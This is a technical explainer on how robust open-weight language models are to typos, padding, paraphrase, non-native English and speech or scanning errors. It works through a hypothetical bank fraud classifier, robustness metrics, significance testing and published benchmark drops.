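# Robustness of open-weight language models to changed inputs, and what can be assured in narrow deployments

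## What is a narrow deployment, and what can change in its input?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next. Its robustness is the extent to which its answers stay correct when that text changes in ways that should make no difference, such as a misspelled word, a stray line break or a rephrased sentence. Developers mostly test models on tidy text, but customers seldom write that way, so a test score can overstate how well a system will work in use.

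The problem is easiest to define in a narrow deployment, which is a system that uses a model for one fixed task, with a known kind of input and an output that someone can check. One example is a system that sorts customer messages. A general chat assistant doesn't qualify, because nobody can list in advance what its users will ask or which reply would be right. A company can build a narrow deployment on an open-weight model. Anyone the licence allows can download, run and inspect the model's trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

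A hypothetical bank receives messages through an app, by post and by telephone, and wants to identify fraud reports quickly. On its own hardware, it runs an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that marks each message "yes" if it reports fraud and "no" otherwise. Messages marked "yes" go to the fraud team, and the rest join the ordinary queue, where a missed report may sit for days.

Real systems come close to this. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters on labelling short messages by purpose. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is the same size as the bank's model, used about 15 gigabytes of memory on a single graphics processor and took 46 milliseconds per message. The best model correctly labelled 71% of the messages in Banking77, a test set of retail-banking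 queries with 77 possible labels. Choosing between the bank's two labels ought to be easier, since 32 of the 41 models scored above 80% on a test set with seven labels.

### One message, from template to decision

A customer writes: "There is a £240 payment on my card that I did not make." The bank's software first inserts this message into a prompt template, which is the fixed text placed around every incoming message. The bank's template contains a question about whether the message reports fraud, an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no", the message itself, and the word "Answer:", in that order. The template that Ganesh and colleagues used for Banking77 contains the model's role (an intent classifier for a banking assistant), the valid labels, an instruction to return only the label, the customer's query, and the word "Label:".

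Next, a component named the tokenizer cuts the whole text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word often makes one token, while a misspelled one may break into several. The model does its arithmetic on numbers that stand for these tokens, and it produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary: a score for that token as the next piece of text. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

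p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the correct answer is "yes", with a logit of 14.2, while "no" has 12.9 and everything else scores far lower. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" are then about 79% and 21%. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the other answers, which here is 1.3.

Many chat applications draw the next token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it reaches a stop signal or a length limit. Greedy decoding suits the bank because the same message should always get the same answer.

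It also hides how close a decision was. The output is "yes" whether the margin is 1.3 or 0.01. If a typo shifts the two logits to 13.1 and 13.4, the margin falls from 1.3 to −0.3 and the output changes to "no", although the probability of "yes" has only fallen from 79% to 43%.

Even with greedy decoding, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts twice to each of 11 models, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed wherever the model supported those settings. The average score was 94.32, where 100 means that no pair of outputs differed in both content and quality. Most of the tasks called for summaries or longer answers, which another model graded, so some of the shortfall may be noise in the grading. One-word answers should vary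 less, but it would still help the bank to send some messages twice before attributing a changed answer to a typo.

Last, a small program turns the model's text into a decision. Ganesh and colleagues' program discards anything after a repeat of the string "query:", tidies the rest, compares it with the label list and counts an invalid output as wrong. Errors can arise at this step alone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored zero on one test set because the reasoning used up the 20 tokens allowed per reply. Unlike a benchmark, the bank can send every unreadable output to a person.

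### Kinds of change

A perturbation is any change to the model's input text, whether in the template or in the message. It is meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing models on altered benchmark questions, uses this task-based definition and adds that the text must still contain the information needed to answer. A judge model checked 2,400 of the altered questions and found five that did not meet this definition. The problems involved words that carry logic or quantity, such as "greater than". In the bank example, "not" is such a word. Deleting it from the message above would mean that the customer had made the payment, so the correct label would change and the model would not be wrong to answer "no".

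| Kind of change | What it does to the bank's input | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "There is a £240 paymnet on my card that I did notmake." | Message |
| Padding characters | Five quotation marks before the text and five after it | Either |
| Template format | The instruction to answer "yes" or "no" moves from before the message to after it | Template |
| Added context | "I have been a customer for twenty years and I am very upset" comes first | Either |
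| Paraphrase | "Someone has spent £240 on my card and it wasn't me." | Either |
| Non-native English | "On my card have one payment £240, I never do this." | Message |
| Speech recognition | "There is a £214 payment on my car that I did not make." | Message |
| Document recognition | "There is a £24O payrnent on my card that I did not rnake." | Message |

The amount of change matters as much as the kind. By default, *Brittlebench* selects each word for typos with probability one half, which is probably far more often than most customers make them. Its padding setting adds five characters at each end, either spaces, quotation marks or new lines. A result for "typos" therefore applies to the particular amount and pattern of typos tested.

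Non-native English is harder to imitate because fluency has several parts. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) split it into content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and the like), and had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at four levels of each. Across 34 open-weight models, less fluent prompts drew lower-quality replies. Weak organization or vocabulary in a prompt carried over into the reply, while misspellings largely did not. By contrast, *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that spelling mistakes hurt translation most, and that phrasing typical of second-language speakers did no significant damage. Because these papers tested writing and translation, the bank can't infer much from them about a yes-or-no label and would have to test its model on its own customers'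 English.

Recognition errors differ from all of these because a machine makes them, after the customer has spoken or written. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a scanned page to text, confuses letters of similar shape, such as "o" and "c". It can also corrupt numbers, break words apart and scramble the reading order of a form. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) tested five open-weight models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on text from forms and receipts, using both clean annotations and the output of three OCR programs. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the model that did best on the clean text did not do best on the OCR text, so a bank that picks its model by testing on typed messages may pick the wrong one for scanned letters.

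Speech recognition can introduce errors that leave no trace in the text. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, Fela and Mowlaee (2026) ran 2,974 recorded requests through a speech recognizer, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a hosted commercial model, assign each one of 77 labels. Background noise changed 13.5% of the labels. Noise-suppression software raised that to 31.8%, even though it improved the audio's score on a standard quality measure. In one case, "Book me a train ticket." became "We're free to go.", a fluent English sentence from which no classifier could recover the request. The customer still wants a ticket, but that information is lost before the text reaches the model. It makes sense to attribute these errors to the recognizer and count them separately from cases where the text still contains the answer and the model misses it.

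The effect of a speech recognition error also depends on which words it changes. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) sorts these errors into corrupted names, corrupted numbers, changes to function words (small grammatical words) and changes to content words. Replacing £240 with £214 should not change the bank's label, but dropping "not" reverses it.

### Who controls what

The right-hand column of the table makes the same division as Bogavelli and colleagues, who separate user-input perturbations, which alter only what an end user could change, from prompt-template perturbations, which alter the order, structure or format of the surrounding instructions. The bank writes its own template, so it can try twenty versions, keep the one that works best and leave it unchanged. Sensitivity to the template is then a risk only when somebody edits the file. Testing several versions is worth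 the effort because *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* found that the initial choice of prompt affected translation quality more than the vast majority of realistic user errors did.

The bank has no such control over customers' messages, which keep arriving. Some changes fall in between. An update to the bank's app might add "Sent from my phone" to every message. No customer would have chosen this, and the team that maintains the model may not hear about it. The bank also chooses its speech recognizer, but it can't control what people say into it.

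### Random and adversarial changes

The changes described so far come from haste, habit or machinery, whereas an adversarial perturbation comes from a deliberate search. Somebody tries variants of a message, sometimes using the model's internal values as a guide, until the model gives a wrong answer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives the usual formal description. Each message has a neighbourhood of altered texts to which a person would still give the same label, and an adversarial example is a text in that neighbourhood that the classifier mislabels. For word substitutions, the neighbourhood contains every text that can be made by swapping words for listed near-synonyms.

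These neighbourhoods grow quickly as more words can be changed. If six words of the fraud message have five acceptable substitutes each, there are six choices in each position, counting the original word, and 6⁶ = 46,656 possible texts. Suppose the model gets 40 of them wrong, which is fewer than one in a thousand. An attacker needs to find only one of the 40, but a test with 100 random variants has about a 92% chance of missing them all.

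*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) turns this into a measure, the share of texts in the neighbourhood that the model still answers correctly:

PR = (variants answered correctly) / (all variants)

Here PR is about 0.9991, which is very good for the average case but falls short of the worst-case standard, a PR of exactly 1. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for a standard in between, because models trained for the average case are brittle and training against the worst case tends to be overly conservative. Under this standard, a model must answer correctly on most perturbations rather than all of them, which for the bank might mean 99% of the variants of each message.

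The middle position looks about right for this bank. A customer who reports fraud wants the message understood and has no reason to look for a wording that fails, unlike a spammer facing a spam filter. But some of the 46,656 texts are more likely than others, because customers share keyboards, autocorrect programs and first languages. One of the 40 bad wordings could therefore be common, and the model would fail every time on a person who habitually writes that way.

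### What open weights allow

Because the parameters are on its own machine, the bank can read the logits for "yes" and "no" on every message and see which decisions were close. Ganesh and colleagues measured confidence with a related quantity, the log-probability of the generated text. They trusted it only on a test set with short labels, because models more often wrote something that wasn't on the list of labels when the labels were longer. The method therefore suits one-word answers well. If the bank instead sends its messages over a network to a provider that runs the model, it may get back only the finished answer.

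The bank can also change the model, either by retraining its parameters or by leaving them unchanged and correcting the intermediate values the model computes. The second method requires access to the inside of the network.

It can also freeze a version, because a downloaded file does not change. Some providers offer dated versions of their models, such as the August 2025 version of GPT-5 that Romanou and colleagues tested, but the provider decides how long each one stays available. A bank that wants last year's test results to apply this year has to keep the tokenizer, the template, the inference software and the answer-reading program as they were, along with the weights. The software release can even determine whether a model runs. Ganesh and colleagues ran everything on one release of the vLLM inference software, at 16-bit precision, and three model families did not load under it.

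### Three strengths of claim

Suppose the bank has done all this and wants to state how reliable the system is. How strong this statement must be depends on the consequences of a missed report and on the bank's legal duties.

The weakest statement is a measured rate: the model mislabelled 20 of 1,000 perturbed messages, or 2%. Anyone can check this result, but it doesn't guarantee the same rate on the next thousand messages.

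From the same 20 errors, the bank can use an exact binomial calculation to get a statistical bound: with 95% confidence, the underlying error rate is below about 2.9%. This bound is valid only if the bank drew its test messages independently and from the same population as future messages, with the same mix of typos, accents and scanned letters. If an app update changes that mix, the bound is no longer justified until the bank tests again. A bound can also apply to a single message. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* estimates PR by sampling variants and bounds the error of the estimate, but when there are too many variants to try them all, sampling can't establish that PR is exactly 1.

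A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that an answer, or a rate of correct answers, holds for a stated set or distribution of perturbations. For example, it might establish that no replacement of up to two words from a given list can change the answer to this message. It would not cover a third replacement or a typo, and a guarantee that the answer will not change is of little use if the answer was wrong. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives certificates for systems that use randomized smoothing, or answering by majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the input, and derives limits on what such certificates can guarantee for text. The bank's message illustrates why limits exist. A set of perturbations wide enough to include the deletion of "not" contains texts with a different correct label, so a system that gave the same answer to all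 of them would be wrong on some.

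## How is robustness to changed inputs measured?

A measured rate is the weakest of these claims, and even it depends on what the bank counts. Suppose the bank labels four customer messages by hand and sends the model four versions of each, namely the original text, a paraphrase, a copy with padding characters and a copy with typos. In the table, 1 means a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. Four messages are far too few for a real test, but they are enough to work out most of the measures by hand.

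| Message | Clean | Paraphrase | Padding | Typos | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 56% |

### Drops, spreads and flips

Let S_j be the accuracy on version j, which is the average of its column.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Value here |
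|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | S_clean − S_j | How many extra errors does this change cause, on balance? | Paraphrase −25 points, padding 0, typos 0 |
| Worst accuracy | min S_j | How bad is the most harmful version in the set? | 50% |
| Spread | max S_j − min S_j | How much does accuracy depend on the version? | 25 points |
| Flip rate | Share of messages whose answer differs from the clean one | How often does this change alter the answer? | Paraphrase 25%, padding 0%, typos 50% |

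Typos change half of the answers here but leave accuracy the same, because the answer to message 2 becomes wrong and the answer to message 3 becomes right. The correction to message 3 doesn't help the customer who sent message 2. If b of n answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the accuracy drop is (b − c)/n. For a yes-or-no task, the flip rate is (b + c)/n, so many answers can flip even when the accuracy drop is small.

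When there are more than two labels, a model can change its answer from one wrong label to another. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) counts only changes between right and wrong as flips, so flip rates from different papers may not be comparable if the papers define flips differently.

"Worst accuracy" can also mean either the lowest accuracy in any column of the table, which is 50%, or the share of messages (rows) that the model gets right in every version, which is 25%. The column figure suits templates, because the bank applies the same one to everybody. The row figure suits customers' wording, because each customer chooses their own, and the worst wording for one message may be harmless for another.

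### Why a worst case depends on the number of variants

Adding a variant to a test can lower the worst accuracy but can't raise it. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between variants according to a normal distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected worst accuracy is 88.3% with 3 variants, 87.5% with 6, 86.7% with 12 and 85.0% with 100. The expected gap between the best and worst accuracy grows from 3.4 points with 3 variants to 10 points with 100, although the model is the same. Some of this growth would appear even if all variants were equally hard, because each accuracy is measured on a limited number of messages and so varies by chance.

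The row figure falls faster. If the model has an independent 95% chance of being right on each wording, it gets 5 out of 5 wordings right 77% of the time and 20 out of 20 right 36% of the time.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues report the drop from the clean input to the most harmful perturbation in each group. The word-level group has six perturbations, while padding, added context and paraphrase have three each. If all the perturbations were equally harmful apart from random variation, the worst of six would lie about 50% further below its group's average than the worst of three. A larger drop for word-level changes is therefore weak evidence that they do more harm, but a larger drop for padding would be convincing. Romanou and colleagues also define their range over the perturbed versions, but the published figures include the clean input as well.

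A quantile avoids most of this problem. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) calculate S_j for each of many templates and report quantiles of the resulting distribution. They read the median as typical performance, and the 5% quantile as what a user unskilled at writing prompts might get. As the number of templates grows, the 5% quantile approaches a fixed value, while the minimum keeps falling. With 20 templates or fewer, though, the 5% quantile is the same as the minimum.

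### POSIX, which uses probabilities

All these measures register only right or wrong answers, or changed ones. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that also registers changes in the model's confidence. Take N versions of one message, x_1 to x_N, and let y_j be the model's answer to x_j, with a length of L_j tokens. The sensitivity for that message is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) · |log( P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) )|

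Each term compares an answer's probability under the version that produced it with its probability under another version. POSIX is the average of ψ over all messages.

In the earlier fraud example, a typo changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The probability of "yes" fell from 79% to 43%, which contributes 0.61 to ψ, and the probability of "no" rose from 21% to 57%, which contributes 0.99. With two versions and one-token answers, ψ is the average of these contributions, 0.80. If the typo had lowered "yes" only to 60%, the answer would have stayed the same and the flip rate would have been zero, but ψ would still have been 0.27. POSIX can therefore show that a system is close to flipping before any answer changes.

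To calculate it, the bank needs the probability that the model gives a particular answer to one version of the input, even though the model may have answered that version differently. With open weights, the bank can read this probability directly.

Chatterjee and colleagues designed POSIX to be independent of the correct answer. A broken model that answered "no" to every message with constant confidence would get a perfect score of zero, so the index can supplement accuracy but can't replace it. In their tests, it clearly distinguished between kinds of change. On multiple-choice questions, the chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.09 for spelling errors and 1.05 for changed templates.

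### Splitting the variance

The results in the first table vary because some messages are harder than others and because some messages get different results in different versions. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources of variation with a standard identity, the law of total variance.

Let y_ij be the entry for message i and version j, p_i the average of row i, and p the average of the whole table. Each entry's distance from p has two parts:

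y_ij − p = (p_i − p) + (y_ij − p_i)

Square both sides and average over all the entries. The cross term vanishes because the deviations within each row add up to zero, which leaves

Var(y) = average of (p_i − p)² + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The first term is the item part and the second is the prompt part, which takes this form because every entry is 0 or 1. For the four messages, p is 9/16, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The variances within the rows are 0, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0, so the prompt part is their average, 0.109. The item part is the remaining 0.137. The prompt share, which Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score, is 0.109/0.246, or 44%. To score a model on several benchmarks, they divide the sum of the prompt parts by the sum of the total variances.

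This share is easy to misread because its denominator depends on how hard the test is. In each of the three tests below, the model answers 10 of the 100 items correctly in exactly half of their versions, and its answers to the other 90 never change.

| Always right | Always wrong | Accuracy | Total variance | Prompt part | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.025 | 10% |
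| 85 | 5 | 90% | 0.090 | 0.025 | 28% |
| 90 | 0 | 95% | 0.048 | 0.025 | 53% |

The share rises from 10% to 53% with no extra flips, because the easier tests have fewer items that are always wrong and so less variance between items. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this kind of saturation effect explains why perturbations account for most of the variance on two of their benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. A very hard test can also produce a high share, because a model that guesses may guess differently for each version of an item, and most of the variance is then within items. This might partly explain the result for GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

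The bank would do better to report the prompt part or a related measure, PromptSensiScore, from *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). PromptSensiScore is the share of pairs of versions of the same message in which the model is right on one version and wrong on the other, averaged over messages. Message 2 has 3 such pairs out of 6 and message 3 has 4 out of 6, so the average over the four messages is 0.29. For right-or-wrong scores and m versions, this equals the prompt part multiplied by 2m/(m − 1), which corrects for the prompt part's tendency to come out too low when there are few versions. Zhuo and colleagues, who tested 12 prompts per item, generally regard a score below 0.1 as high robustness, though they add that tasks differ in what they require. For fraud reports, 0.1 seems far too lenient, because the bank would catch the report in one wording and miss it in the other for one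 pair of wordings in ten.

### Sampling noise in single runs

If each version is run only once and the software draws tokens at random, an answer may change between two versions merely because the draw differed. The full decomposition has a third part for variation between repeated runs of the same text, but with only one run per version, the prompt part includes this variation. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe their prompt part as an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations.

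*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a direct way to separate sampling noise from the effect of wording, which is to ask the same question again with a different random seed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, did this at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Disagreement between two random draws is proportional to their variance, so about 38% of the variation that would have been attributed to the wording in a single run was sampling noise. Under greedy decoding, repeated runs differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings.

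### Accessibility profiles

Faghih and colleagues' main proposal, published in October 2026, is to keep every value in the right-hand column of the first table instead of reducing them to one number. The accessibility A of a message is the probability that the model answers correctly when given a wording drawn at random from the reasonable ways of writing it. The share of tested wordings that the model gets right estimates A. A message is reliable if the share is 1, absent if it is 0 and brittle if it lies between. The accessibility profile is the set of these shares for all messages in the test. Of the four messages, 25% are reliable, 50% brittle and 25% absent.

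Two summaries of the profile describe what happens over k random wordings of the same message:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k, the chance of at least one correct answer

Reliable@k = average of A^k, the chance that all k answers are correct

For k = 1, both equal the mean accessibility. For larger k they can rank two models in opposite orders, as in this invented pair:

| Model | Behaviour | Mean accessibility | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
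|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Right on every wording of 90% of messages, wrong on every wording of the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Y | Right on 90% of the wordings of every message | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

Faghih and colleagues prove when this must happen. For each threshold τ, plot the share of messages whose accessibility is at least τ. The area under this curve is the mean accessibility. If two models have equal means and their curves cross once, the model whose curve is higher at the right-hand end does at least as well on every Reliable@k and no better on any Access@k. Here that is model X, whose curve is flat at 90%, while Y's stays at 100% up to τ = 0.9 and then falls to zero. Reliable@k favours accessibility values at the extremes because A^k curves upwards as A increases, while Access@k favours values in the middle because 1 − (1 − A)^k curves downwards. For k = 2 the two measures add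 up to twice the mean, so if two models have equal means, one model's lead on Reliable@2 equals its deficit on Access@2.

They compared 118 pairs of models with mean accessibility within 2 points of each other. Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 53% of the pairs, but these reversals were usually small, and both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between two open-weight models that a bank might well consider. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5, with nearly identical means.

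Faghih and colleagues recommend Access@k where someone can easily detect a failure and try again, and Reliable@k where failures may pass unnoticed. It is not clear which measure suits the bank. A customer who writes once has a 10% chance of a wrong label from either model. If the bank doesn't respond and the customer writes again in new words, the chance that at least one message is labelled correctly is 90% with X and 99% with Y. Y would then be the better choice, even though nobody at the bank noticed the first failure. X's errors are easier to find in testing, though, because any wording reveals them.

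The method has limits for the bank. GPT-4.1-mini, a hosted commercial model, wrote the alternative wordings, so the published profiles cover paraphrases but not typos or recognition errors. The profiles also give every wording equal weight, however common it is. Finally, the share of messages rated reliable can fall but not rise as more wordings are tested, so, like any worst-of-k figure, it is hard to interpret without the number of wordings.

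### Is the drop real?

If accuracy falls from 95.0% on 1,000 clean messages to 93.5% on the same messages with typos, the difference might be chance. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, addresses this situation. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to compare results on the same 164 coding problems under different prompts, and Kübler and colleagues use it to compare a model with a compressed copy of itself. Suppose the bank's results are:

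| | Correct with typos | Wrong with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when clean | 925 | 25 |
| Wrong when clean | 10 | 40 |

The bank can judge which version does better only from the 35 messages whose results differed, since the other 965 had the same result both times. Of the 35, b = 25 went from right to wrong and c = 10 from wrong to right. If typos had no net effect, each of the 35 would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of 25 or more going from right to wrong would then be 0.8%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This calculation is the exact one-sided version of the test that Kübler and colleagues recommend. McNemar's original statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), is 6.4 here and gives an approximate two-sided version.

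If the bank treats the two accuracies as coming from separate groups of messages, it gets a probability of about 7% and might wrongly dismiss the drop as noise. That calculation includes random variation in how hard the sampled messages are, which affects both accuracies equally and cancels out when the bank compares the results message by message.

The test detects only a net change. If 100 answers went from correct to wrong and 100 others went from wrong to correct, it would detect no change, even with a flip rate of 20%. It also requires independent messages, so counting five misspelled copies of one message as five messages in the table would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

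Kübler and colleagues' analysis also shows how large a test must be. For a one-sided test, the number of messages needed is roughly

n = (z_α + z_power)² × flip rate / (accuracy drop)²

where z_α and z_power are standard normal values for the permitted rate of false alarms and the desired chance of detecting a real drop. With 5% false alarms, an 80% chance of detection and a flip rate of 3.5%, the bank needs about 540 messages to detect a drop of 2 points and about 2,200 to detect a drop of 1 point.

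### How many variants are enough?

A few variants per message are enough to estimate average accuracy. With n messages and m random variants of each, the variance of the estimated average is (V_item + V_prompt/m)/n, where V_item and V_prompt are the long-run item and prompt parts of the variance. If these are 0.07 and 0.02, the standard error with 1,000 messages is 0.95 points with one variant each and 0.87 with four, and more variants cannot bring it below 0.84. If the bank instead uses the same 1,000 model calls to test four variants of 250 messages, the standard error rises to 1.7 points. For the same number of calls, new messages therefore reduce the error more than new variants do, although a person has to label each new message.

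A similar rule applies to repeated runs of the same text. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) recommends choosing the number of repeats, K, so that the average variance between runs, divided by K, is much smaller than the variance between items. Running more repeats than that adds little precision.

Faghih and colleagues found that two wordings of half the items, which take as many prompts as one ordinary run, estimated mean accessibility about as precisely as the ordinary run estimated accuracy, except on their smallest benchmark (106 items). *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) reports that its estimates of instability levelled off at 16 prompts for five of six kinds of change. Those prompts appear to be different questions rather than variants of one question, and 16 would be too few for rare failures. If 2% of messages flip, a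 sample of 16 contains no flips 72% of the time.

Finding which wordings of a message cause failures takes many more variants. If one wording in twenty causes a failure, the bank needs 59 random wordings of that message to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

Templates raise a question of cost, because testing 100 templates on every item takes 100 times as many model calls as testing one. Maia Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, runs only a balanced sample of the combinations and predicts the rest with a model from educational testing:

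P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

Here θ_i is the quality of template i and β_j is the difficulty of item j. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the quantiles for 100 templates with about as much computation as two ordinary runs. The bank may not need this method, because running 100 templates on 1,000 messages takes about 77 minutes at 46 milliseconds per message, the speed that Ganesh and colleagues measured for a model of this size.

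### A test protocol for the bank

1. **Fix the system and the standard.** The bank chooses its template on separate messages, because the best of twenty templates on the test messages would look better than it really is. It then freezes everything from the weights to the answer-reading program, and writes down the largest drop it will accept.

2. **Collect real messages.** A random sample is a poor choice here. If 5% of messages report fraud, 1,000 messages contain about 50 reports, and a model that always answers "no" scores 95%. The bank instead draws 1,000 fraud reports and 1,000 other messages, and has people label them.

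3. **Make the variants.** Seven of the eight kinds of change described earlier can reach the customer's message, all except template format. The bank makes five variants of each kind for every message and marks one of the five in advance for McNemar's test. For speech and scanned letters it uses the output of its own recognition software, with a person's transcription as the clean version. People check a sample of all the variants for changes that alter the correct label.

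4. **Run everything, and run the clean messages twice.** This takes 74,000 model calls, or just under an hour at 46 milliseconds each. The repeated clean messages show how many flips occur when nothing has changed. The bank saves the margins as well.

5. **Report fraud reports and other messages separately.** For each kind of change, the bank states the accuracy drop, b and c, the result of McNemar's test, and the shares of messages that the model got right in all five variants and in at least one. It counts unreadable outputs on their own, since these go to a person. With seven tests on each group of messages, it should require a probability below 0.05/7, or about 0.7%, before it declares a drop real. The 0.8% in the example above would narrowly miss. At this stricter level, 1,000 messages give about an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point drop if 3.5% of labels flip.

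6. **Weight the results by real traffic.** If 30% of fraud reports contain typos and typos cost 2 points, they add 0.6 points to the share of reports that the bank misses. Scanned letters that make up 3% of reports and cost 10 points add 0.3. The bank should therefore work on typos first, even though scanning does more damage to each message it affects.

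## How much accuracy do open-weight models lose?

Heavy typos lower open-weight models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by about 7 to 9 points. Other changes lower it by anywhere from zero to more than 20 points, and the most harmful change differs between models. These figures come from the October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*; an earlier version, from March, has different figures. Romanou and her colleagues gave six open-weight and two commercial models the same six multiple-choice tests, on general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, and applied 15 perturbations one at a time. The figures below come from prompts without worked examples.

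| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop: typos | Drop: quotation marks | Drop: persona | Drop: new sentence structure | Average of the worst drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
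| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 21.6 | 14.8 | −1.8 | 11.5 |

The last column averages a model's worst drop in each of the four groups of perturbations. By this measure, the open-weight models lose between 3.6 and 11.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 loses less than any of them, and GPT-5's loss is in the middle of their range. Three open-weight models have larger average losses than GPT-5, although Romanou and colleagues describe GPT-5's declines as the largest.

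The average loss depends heavily on padding. Without padding, the three Qwen models lose an average of 3.0, 3.4 and 3.7 points, from the largest model to the smallest, and most of Qwen3 8B's apparent weakness disappears. For a bank that strips stray characters from messages before they reach the model, these figures are more relevant than the averages that include padding.

Drops in points can also mislead when two models start from different accuracy levels. Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B both lose 9.3 points to typos. If guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%, Qwen keeps 82% of its advantage over guessing, while Llama keeps only half.

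### Typos and spacing

The models' accuracy losses from typos are too similar to rank them by. When Romanou and colleagues resampled their six benchmarks, the 95% interval for Qwen3 32B's worst word-level drop was 3.2 to 15.6 points, which includes the figure for every other model in the table.

The effects of the other word-level changes vary more. Deleting small words such as "the" and "of" lowers the open-weight models' accuracy by 5 to 7 points. When random runs of extra spaces are added, the Qwen models lose 1 to 2.5 points and the Llama models lose 5.5 to 9.4. Joining neighbouring words lowers accuracy by less than a point for every open-weight model except Llama 3.1 8B, which loses 2.5.

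Few customers misspell half their words, so the bank needs to know how much accuracy models lose when there are fewer typos. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, at three typo rates. At the lowest rate, 0.1, GPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 2.0 and Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.6. At the highest rate, 0.7, they lost 4.9, 6.3 and 6.6 points respectively.

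Llama 3 8B lost 10.5 points at the lowest typo rate and 19.1 at the highest, but these figures may be unreliable. Its clean score of 69.2% is identical to Qwen's, and more than half of its total loss occurs at the lowest rate, which barely affects the other models. A clean score that is too high would explain the large loss at that rate.

The study by Ganesh and colleagues is the most relevant to the bank because its models sorted short messages by purpose. They tested 41 models on 500 requests to a voice assistant, with 60 possible labels, and applied four changes to the requests. They focused on the 28 models that labelled more than 30% of the unchanged requests correctly, since a model that is nearly always wrong has little accuracy to lose.

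Typos did by far the most damage, and the losses varied widely:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop from typos | Accuracy with typos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 1.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.2 | 6.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 71.8 | 11.7 | 60.1 |
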